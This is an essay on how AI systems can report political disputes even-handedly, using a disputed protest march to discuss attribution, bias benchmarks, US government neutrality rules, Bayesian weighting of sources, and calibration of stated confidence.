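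Someone who believed the police figure will probably believe a higher one after reading about the photographs, so the report will have changed an opinion. A report that never did this would be useless. The aim should be for opinions to change because of the evidence, not because of slanted wording or selection. There is good reason to worry about slant. In a University of Washington study, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a standard, liberal-biased or conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean in its direction than people who used the standard one.

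Everyone could accept the sentence "A march took place on Saturday", but only because it leaves out everything in dispute. The police and the organisers might also accept a compromise of 95,000, halfway between their figures, although no evidence supports it.

For factual claims, applying the same standards is the most useful of the four meanings, because a developer can write the standards down and outsiders can check whether the system follows them. Acceptance still matters, since people learn little from a report they refuse to believe.

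### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be completely neutral. Neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a report's consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the system's developers are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with political views produce the training data and rate the answers, and because a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

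Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a reply from political philosophy that a system could be neutral in how it justifies its choices, by never relying on the idea that one way of life is better than another. This is possible if people accept that this rule rests on values such as tolerance.

The arguments are also stronger against some of the four meanings than others. A system can report three crowd counts with their methods without finding a political midpoint, and it can ask every party how it counted. But even a fair standard can have unequal effects. Requiring photographic evidence favours whoever can afford a drone or controls permission to fly one. Complete neutrality may therefore be impossible, but that doesn't justify questioning only one side's figures.

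Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question of whether the march was a riot.

| Approximation | What the user would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds useful facts |
| Avoidance | A legal definition of "riot", without applying it | Doesn't answer the question |
| Reasonable pluralism | The ministry's view and the organisers' view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
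| Output transparency | One view, with a label saying it is one-sided | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | The shared answer can be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that fits the user's own politics | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| System transparency | An answer from a system with published biases | Knowing about a bias doesn't remove its effect |
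| Neutrality through diversity | Different answers from differently biased systems | The user has to compare them |

Attributing each claim to its source is closest to reasonable pluralism, and both can make a settled question look open. Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, which the researchers thought it should answer directly. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. But GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, including its own, and human checks of a small sample produced only 75% agreement.

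### What the tests measure

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether people on both sides accept AI answers as neutral. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, so Republican suspicion can't explain the whole result.

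For example, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality. But the ratings measure how an answer looks to people, and Hall acknowledges that they may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. All three researchers are academics, but Hall also advises Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, according to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*.

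A paired-prompt test checks whether a model holds both sides to the same standard by making the same request from two opposing standpoints, such as an essay defending the police's conduct at a march and an essay condemning it. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Its main score reflects how often a model gave both sides similarly helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Separate measures covered refusals and whether an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 acknowledged it most often, in 46% of answers.

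Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. It also gave Claude its standing instructions, which call for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without theirs. This may have helped Claude, although Gemini still scored highest. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic published the prompts, so others can repeat the test with a different grader.

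OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers more kinds of bias but tests only OpenAI's models. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less bias, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions increased bias more than strongly worded conservative ones.

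OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers aren't about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also excluded web search, so it didn't test which sources ChatGPT finds or favours. It penalises a model for presenting a political opinion as its own, so attributing the opinion to someone would improve the model's score on that measure.

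The Washington Post tested whether models include both sides without being told to, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results from June 2026. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as a conservative model, also gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Giving both sides equal space can require a system to present a case for nearly any position, and Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

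The newspaper has ties to two AI companies. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and the newspaper has a content agreement with OpenAI. But OpenAI's model had the worst result, so there is no obvious sign that the agreement influenced the test.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports on an audit that used AI judges to check 12,542 answers about the news from four chatbots for slant. The same audit found errors in many answers about elections. Experts from both parties defined good answers, and the company adjusted the AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed. Forum AI's business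 is evaluating AI, so it benefits when people believe chatbots need evaluation.

The largest test, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), covers Sweden. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on each of 107 policy proposals before the September 2026 election. Each task had neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which made 148,302 requested texts in total. A language model rated each text's stance, and the researchers converted the ratings for the neutral versions into an average between −2 (complete opposition) and 2 (complete support).

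Of Grok's texts on introducing a third legal gender, for example, 12 were mainly supportive, 25 neutral and 37 mainly opposed, for an average of −0.46. The other models averaged 0.83. Grok's texts were more supportive than the other models' of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, averaging 1.22 compared with −0.03.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though no difference between a model's distances to two parties was statistically significant. The distances are hard to interpret because the parties' positions were all −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly neutral texts would average 0 on every proposal and be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. Even the "neutral" tasks included requests such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a supportive text might just follow the instructions. Human validation of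 the ratings was also incomplete. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) lists the study's funders as a research programme and a Wallenberg family fund, neither of which sells a chatbot.

None of these tests directly measures whether the answers change people's opinions. A system could pass them all and still influence readers through its choice of facts, or fail one without influencing anyone.

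### Why the same company gets different verdicts

The table compares results for three companies that appear in most of the tests.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings, 2025 | Strongest left-leaning slant | Weakest slant, close to neutral | Second-strongest left-leaning slant |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025 | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
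| Washington Post, 2026 | 80% only left-leaning | 7% only left-leaning | 40% only left-leaning |
| NewsBench, 2026 | Failures lean left, 16 to 1 | Failures lean left, 5 to 1 | Failures lean right, 4 to 1 |
| Swedish proposals, 2026 | Mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 | Mostly neutral texts on 43 of 107 | Mostly neutral texts on 9 of 107 |

Some differences come from changes in the models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used political quizzes to test seven chatbots and found no significant change in response to Washington politics, with Grok as the one notable exception. Grok's change may help explain why Americans saw xAI's models as strongly left-leaning in 2025, while Forum AI found that Grok leaned right in 2026.

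Results also depend on what the testers compare a model with. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. It can therefore be the most conservative of the major chatbots and still lean left overall on a particular set of questions. The choice of parties also matters, because a position near the middle of Swedish politics can be well to the left in American politics. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with each other and with eight parties. In the United States, an earlier study with a similar design found that all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

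The kind of request matters even more. A model that writes an excellent one-sided essay for whoever asks can pass a paired-prompt test, but would do badly on a test that requires both sides in every answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude scored 95% and 96% on the company's test. Two months later, the Washington Post found that a newer Claude model gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. These results are compatible, because treating opposing requests equally doesn't stop a model from choosing a side when the user hasn't.

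Forum AI gave the chatbots two statements, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, and the judges failed both answers. The answers could have passed Anthropic's main measure if they were equally helpful, but under OpenAI's evaluation they might have counted as amplifying the user's slant. Someone who wants a writing assistant may prefer Anthropic's standard, but someone researching voter ID laws needs an answer that doesn't change with the wording of the question.

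AI graders are another source of disagreement. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with these weaknesses could find a left-leaning slant in neutral text and miss a right-leaning slant elsewhere. Agreement between two AI graders doesn't rule out these errors, since both may make them.

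### The US government's rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

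In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. The memo required them to include both principles in new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. An agency can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memo lists paired prompts as one possible test but sets no passing score. It exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It doesn't regulate chatbots that companies offer the public. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

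Agencies were still putting the rules into practice in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause, and Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause's "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute. The agency issued a final version before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave its effective date as 19 October. On 23 October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sent its buyers guidance on both principles.

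### Would attribution satisfy the rules?

Attribution fits much of the order's wording. Reporting each crowd count with its source acknowledges that the information is contradictory. Naming the ministry as the source of the word "riot" shows the user whose judgement it is. Vought's memo allows agencies to ask suppliers about features that cite sources or show where an answer came from.

But attributing every claim could violate the first principle, because a system that reported the evidence on vaccines and autism as one opinion among several would hardly be prioritising scientific inquiry. However, if it stated the evidence plainly, someone who rejects that evidence could accuse it of violating the second principle.

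The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes this conflict harder to avoid. Under its contract clause, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", but the clause doesn't define "viewpoint". Read literally, it could apply to any factual finding that contradicts a political claim, although it also requires accurate answers. A sensible reading would forbid a system from favouring a viewpoint because of its politics, but allow it to report that the evidence is against that viewpoint.

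Under the clause, the supplier tests its own model and the department decides whether the supplier has complied. That decision must be reasonable, and the supplier gets a chance to correct the problem before the department withholds payment. The supplier could also challenge the decision under federal contract law. But the government is a party to many of the disputes its AI systems describe. If the CDC bought a research system under a similar clause, its officials could be judging whether the system's answer about vaccines was biased after the agency had rewritten its page on the subject.

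In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall wrote that the administration hadn't yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. He has also argued for judges who are independent of both AI companies and the government. Forum AI offers to provide such judges, but independence from those two isn't enough, because an outside evaluator also has customers and someone has to choose its experts.

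### Whether accuracy and balance can conflict

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues suggested that training for truthfulness may conflict with political neutrality in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, to prefer true statements to false ones. When the models then scored political statements, they tended to score left-leaning ones higher, most clearly on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions. The preference was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

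One explanation is that the evidence favours left-leaning positions on some of these subjects. Others are that the datasets of true statements had a political slant, or that the models had learned to associate truthful-sounding language with the left. The experiment couldn't fully separate these explanations, and the models it tested are now old.

NewsBench gives little support to the idea that a chatbot must be slanted to be accurate. ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors, with at least one in about 9% of its answers, and its neutrality failures leaned left more heavily than the other chatbots' did. Claude's failures leaned left almost as heavily, but 41% of its answers contained an error. Grok leaned right, and 43% of its answers contained an error. Four chatbots are too few to establish a relationship between slant and accuracy in either direction, but they show that a left-leaning slant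 doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Accuracy also can't explain a preference for one side on questions that facts don't settle, such as whether to keep the death penalty. A system can give the strongest arguments on both sides without saying anything false. Many of the topics in the study of users' ratings were of this kind, so unwelcome facts in the models' answers don't fully explain the slant that people perceived.

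On factual questions, balance conflicts with accuracy if it means giving each side equal space or an equal number of corrections. Suppose the organisers made ten checkable claims about the march and four were false, while the police made ten and one was false. A system that reported all five errors would look hostile to the organisers. If it reported one error from each side, it would look balanced but omit three of the organisers' errors. Fisher and colleagues make the related point that if one side's sources are less reliable, a system required to be politically balanced may have to include worse information.

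Applying the same standards avoids this conflict in principle, because equal standards don't require equal results. They will count against different people on different subjects. Some right-wing politicians reject the evidence that humans are warming the climate, while some left-wing campaigners reject the evidence that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat. The practical risk is that developers will train their models to add doubt to whichever findings one side dislikes, in order to improve user ratings or satisfy government buyers.

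## How much confidence to state for a claim that stays in dispute

A model that adds doubt to findings one side dislikes is stating the wrong amount of confidence. Attribution can hide this mistake, because a sentence like "Police said that marchers threw stones first" reports only what the police said. The probability that they said it is close to 100% if the model has read their statement, but the sentence would be equally accurate whether the probability that marchers threw stones first was 5% or 95%.

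American courts use the rule against hearsay to separate evidence that someone said something from evidence that it is true. The Tenth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, explains that hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it as unreliable. A witness who heard an officer blame the marchers could testify that the officer had said so, if that mattered to the case, but usually couldn't offer the officer's statement as proof that marchers threw anything.

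The probability that a source made the claim attributed to it can also be low. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a magazine that had never published it.

### Why a source's interest is evidence

In Goldman's account, the strength of a report depends on how much more likely the source is to make it if it is true than if it is false. A source's stake in the claim changes that ratio. The table shows how this could work for the tear gas claim, starting from even odds and using invented percentages in the two middle columns.

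| What the police say | Probability if marchers threw first | Probability if police fired first | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deny firing first | 95% | 80% | 54% that marchers threw first |
| They don't comment on the order | 4% | 5% | 56% that police fired first |
| They admit firing first | 1% | 15% | 94% that police fired first |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If *H* is a claim and *S* is a statement about it, then

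*P*(*H* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / [*P*(*S* | *H*) *P*(*H*) + *P*(*S* | not *H*) *P*(not *H*)]

The probability that the denial is true is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5), or 0.54. The denial is weak evidence because the police would probably make it either way. The probability that the admission is true is (0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or 0.94. If a bystander with no stake in the matter would blame the marchers 95% of the time if they threw first and 10% of the time if they didn't, the same accusation from the bystander would raise the probability that the marchers threw first from 50% to 90%.

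The organisers have the opposite interest. If they would accuse the police 95% of the time when the police fired first and 80% of the time when the police didn't, their accusation exactly cancels the police denial. A report that presents both statements, each perfectly attributed, then leaves the reader 50% confident that the police fired first.

*Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies a similar idea. It makes an exception to the hearsay rule for statements so damaging to the speaker that no reasonable person would make them without believing them. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court read the exception narrowly, to cover only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A system should likewise separate the parts of a statement that damage the speaker from the parts that don't. If a police commander said that officers fired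 first because the organisers had planned an attack, only the admission that officers fired first would go against the commander's interest.

The 94% depends heavily on the assumption that the police would almost never admit to something they hadn't done. A commander might do so under pressure, or to discredit a predecessor. If the chance of a false admission were 5% instead of 1%, the result would be 75%.

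How much confidence to state also depends on the starting odds, which the disagreement itself can't supply. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) studied RAG models given documents that contradict the answers the models would give on their own. They tested AdaCAD, a method that follows the documents more strongly the more they change the model's predictions. When the documents were wrong, AdaCAD gave them an average weight of 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong, so the weight was almost no help in deciding which to believe. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, wrong documents led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it. Similarly, the gap between 40,000 and 150,000 marchers shows that the counts conflict but not which is closer to the truth.

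### Uncertainty that evidence can reduce

A claim can have a probability of 50% because nobody has investigated it, or because two careful investigations reached opposite conclusions. *ICD 203*, the analytic standard that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US agencies, therefore asks analysts to state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. When the CIA favoured a laboratory origin for COVID-19 with "low confidence", it meant that the basis for its judgement was weak, not that a laboratory origin was improbable.

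The National Intelligence University found that an earlier version of the directive didn't define its confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. An AI report would do better to describe the basis for its confidence in words, for example by writing that the only evidence for the order of events is what the two sides say.

A report can give a probability that police fired first at a march because better evidence could change it, even if none ever turns up. Better evidence could also change an estimate of how many marchers threw stones, which is relevant to calling the march a "riot". But it wouldn't settle whether that word is fair or whether the marchers' cause was just. Giving a 60% chance that the cause was just would present a disagreement over values as missing information. Some philosophers do assign probabilities to moral claims to guide their own choices, but no discovery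 would show whether the 60% was well judged. The report can instead explain what each side values and, if there is a poll, how many people agree with each side.

Technical work on uncertainty tends to leave out claims that stay in dispute. *ERA* (2026), for example, separates a RAG system's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the data, and measures how far the retrieved documents conflict with what the model has learned. A dispute over whether a cause is just needn't involve any of these, since both sides may know the same facts and understand the question the same way.

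People notice mistakes in both directions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected complaints about AI answers, including that they treat moral questions as matters of cost and benefit, and that they suggest both sides could be right when the evidence mostly favours one.

### Why scoring needs an outcome

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims turn out to be true. If a system gives 100 claims a probability of 80%, about 80 of them should be true. A scoring rule measures the quality of individual probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines it as a function *s*(*q*, *o*) of a forecast *q* and an outcome *o*. The best known is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

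(*q* − *o*)²

The outcome *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who believes the claim is 80% likely expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.2, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

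The score can't be calculated without *o*. If no recording of the tear gas ever surfaces, nobody can score a system that gave 54% or one that gave 94%.

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, accept that calibrating a whole open-ended report is largely infeasible. Their system instead splits the report into specific questions and gives each answer a confidence score. On a set of difficult search questions, its calibration error was 0.34, where 0 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.53 for the worst of the six other models. Its lead over Claude is small, and its error is still large. Splitting a report also makes only some of it testable. In a report on the march, a developer could check the system's confidence about the date and route, but good results there wouldn't show that it was well calibrated on who started the violence.

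### What developers can measure instead

Some disputes are eventually resolved, for example when a court releases police radio logs or an inquiry finds a recording. A developer can save the probabilities a system gives for disputed claims, with their dates, and score them once the disputes are resolved. Disputes resolved before the model was trained are less useful as a test, because the model may have already learned the outcome.

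AI systems can already give useful probabilities for events whose outcomes become known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, so the institute planned to collect new ones. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested three general research agents, two OpenAI deep research models and one open-source agent, on 142 prediction-market questions that resolved in May 2026. All three had worse Brier scores than a system built for forecasting, which also ran fewer searches. The paper describes the agents' approach to forecasting as "fundamentally narrative".

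The disputes that get resolved tend to be those where somebody kept a record and a court or journalist could get it, so they are not typical. A system could be well calibrated on them and still be badly calibrated on disputes where a government destroys the records.

Another option is to score forecasts of what other people will conclude. *ForecastBench* (2024) does a version of this for market questions that are still open by comparing each forecast with the crowd's forecast from the day before. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that may never resolve, such as how many deaths a mask mandate prevented. The method divides good forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. In a test on questions that did have answers, with 1,284 participants according to the review *Mechanisms for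 belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), forecasts were about as accurate as when people were rewarded for being right.

The method works only if the forecasters expect each other to look for the truth, because if they expect a lazy guess, they do best by making the same guess. It also discourages them from using information that they think the other group lacks. Two copies of the same AI model would probably give the same answer whether or not it was right. It would be safer to have the system predict how a panel of independent crowd researchers will judge the three counts, then ask the panel. This would be a valuable test of how well the system predicts expert opinion, but not of how accurately it estimates the number of marchers.

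A developer can also check whether a system's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gives a 54% chance that marchers threw first and a 60% chance that police fired first, at least one figure is wrong, because they add up to 114%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such errors by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. But forcing a model's forecasts to be consistent did not make them more accurate, and a system that answered 50% to every question would pass the simplest check regardless of the evidence.

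An AI system shouldn't present a conclusion as firm after a single attempt, because its answer may change when the question is reworded or even repeated. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same medical trial reports with opposite questions, such as whether a treatment is safe and whether it is dangerous. The two answers agreed on what the evidence showed 72.0% of the time. When the same positive question was asked twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Opposite framing therefore added some inconsistency, but most of it was there without the change in framing.

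*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether models gave the same advice when a risk was described as a chance of gain or as the matching chance of loss. Changing the description mostly moved answers into or out of "uncertain" and rarely turned a yes into a no. Stating both probabilities reduced the disagreement to about the level seen when a model repeatedly answered the same prompt. For the march, this suggests writing "54% that marchers threw first, 46% that police fired first" in the notes that the model reads.

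### One-sided answers in a cautious tone

In *DeepTRACE* (September 2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited the research modes of five products for both balance and tone. They put 168 debate questions to them and used a language model to sort the statements in each answer. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and its tone also got the top confidence score of five. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

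| Research mode | Statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident | Share of one-sided answers with the most confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 142 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 28% |
| YouChat | 53 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 31% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Gemini | 24 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

Copilot had the worst result for one-sidedness because it nearly always left out one side of the debate. It never did so in the most confident tone, which gave it the best result for overconfidence, but readers would be mistaken to take its milder tone as a sign that it had weighed both sides carefully.

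The test for balance was also very easy to pass, because a report needed only one statement against the question's position. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements, so their length may partly explain its lower failure rate.

Other features of the audit may make the products look worse than they are. The questions were leading, such as why bottled water should be banned, and a one-sided answer to that does what the user asked. The researchers also didn't check whether answers were correct, and a one-sided answer to a settled question can be correct. A language model scored the tone, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.72 on a sample of 100 answers. The results date from August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

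### Why cautious wording is not calibration

A model can write "it is likely that" before every claim, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether it is calibrated, because that depends on how often the claims are true.

Hedging phrases don't seem to have a stable meaning even within one model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the model's other answers that did not contradict that sentence. They averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. If "I think" had a stable meaning and went with an average confidence of 0.7 on one set of questions, it should go with about 0.7 on the next.

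Predicting GPT-5's confidence from a phrase's average gave an error of 0.11 on new questions from the same set, but 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on different sets was only 0.12, but the ranking of its phrases changed between sets, with a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. Other models' rankings were more stable, though for several of them this was largely because sentences with no hedge reliably ranked near the top.

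This measure of confidence shows only how consistently a model repeats an answer. A model trained on a government's scripted news might give the official answer every time, and would count as highly confident.

It helps to give expressions of confidence fixed meanings. ODNI assigns each one a probability range, so "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The invented police denial would fall in the first range and the admission in the second. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that first estimates a calibrated confidence and then chooses a hedging phrase to match. This only works if the estimate is good, and recent studies suggest that agents' estimates usually aren't.

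*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking answers by reliability, but not as probabilities. One suggested cause is that an agent rates an action after committing to it, which favours justification over criticism. Consistent with this explanation, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *DualStake* that confidence stated after the last search was a better guide to accuracy than confidence stated after the answer. They tested only small Qwen models, but a developer can easily apply the result by having the system record a probability before it drafts the report.

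Conflicting documents make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that swapping the order of a correct document and one that contradicted it changed both the models' answers and their stated confidence. A probability should not depend on whether the police statement or the organisers' statement comes first in the notes. A stated probability also can't make up for a biased search, since, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a report can cite its sources accurately and still draw on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

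### Is attribution a way to avoid judgement?

A system that writes only "police say" and "organisers say" can hardly ever be wrong. It passes checks on whether documents support its sentences, avoids the penalty in OpenAI's evaluation for stating political opinions as the model's own, and gives neither party much to complain about. But it leaves the reader, who has less time and has read fewer documents, to work out who is right. Much attributed writing, by people as well as machines, can fairly be criticised for this.

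But nothing about attribution requires a system to stop there. For the tear gas, a report could say:

> Police say that marchers threw stones first, and organisers say that police fired first. Each side would probably make its claim whatever had happened, and no recording has surfaced. On this evidence, the two versions are about equally likely.

If a police commander later admitted that officers had fired first, the system could keep both sides' statements, add the admission, and put the probability that police fired first at 75% to 94%, depending on how often police admit to things they didn't do.

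Pham Van and Tran built a system that works roughly this way. It gives one answer based on the documents and another based on the model's own knowledge, estimates the probability that each is right, and commits to the likelier one only if its probability is above 50%. The threshold follows from their scoring. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining scores zero, so an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. On a scale where 100 means every answer was right, their system scored 45.3 with one model and 35.0 with another, while the best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. So the system still reached conclusions while keeping both sources visible, and it reached more good ones than methods that give a single answer.

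A false accusation against a crowd or a police force probably does more harm than a correct one does good. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, the system should commit to an answer only when its confidence is above 80%. Under that rule, it would leave the order of events open after the police denial, but would probably settle it after an admission if the rate of false admissions were as low as 1%.

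The comparison with politics has limits. The researchers used questions with known answers, and the gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The system also did best when they told it how often its documents were right. Nobody can supply that figure for police statements about disputed marches, and a ministry and a protest movement would propose very different figures.

The strongest reason for hesitating to print a probability is that the number looks more precise than the guesses behind it and makes the AI system one more source with a view. The report should therefore treat the system as a source. It can present the probability as the system's own estimate, give a range, and name the assumption that affects it most, so that a reader who trusts the police more can start from different odds. The report should also date the estimate so that someone can check its accuracy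 if a recording ever appears.

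## How readers respond to attributed disputes and source labels

A system can name every speaker, give a dated probability and state the assumption behind it, but readers may still ignore or misread this information. Researchers have tested parts of this problem on people, mostly with news stories and more recently with AI text.

Many of these experiments measure trust, but a new format can raise trust without helping readers tell a report's correct claims from its errors. This would happen if the format made readers 10 points more likely to believe both. Readers get better at telling them apart only if the gap between belief in correct claims and belief in errors widens.

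### Stories that resolve a dispute and stories that don't

A journalism experiment by Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, used a situation similar to the march. In it, 436 students were given a news story about how a protest against a company got out of hand. One version reported the two sides' competing accounts of the facts without checking them. The other added three paragraphs that checked the claims, confirming some from each side and rejecting others.

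Students who read the extra paragraphs ended up with more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. According to a summary by the American Press Institute, they also rated the story higher for being unbiased and credible (5.64 out of 10, compared with 5.23 for the version that left the dispute open) and for meeting their need for information (4.45, compared with 3.80). These gains are small, but a developer who avoids adjudication for fear of looking biased would have predicted a loss. The experiment couldn't show whether readers would distrust a bad adjudication, because no version contained one.

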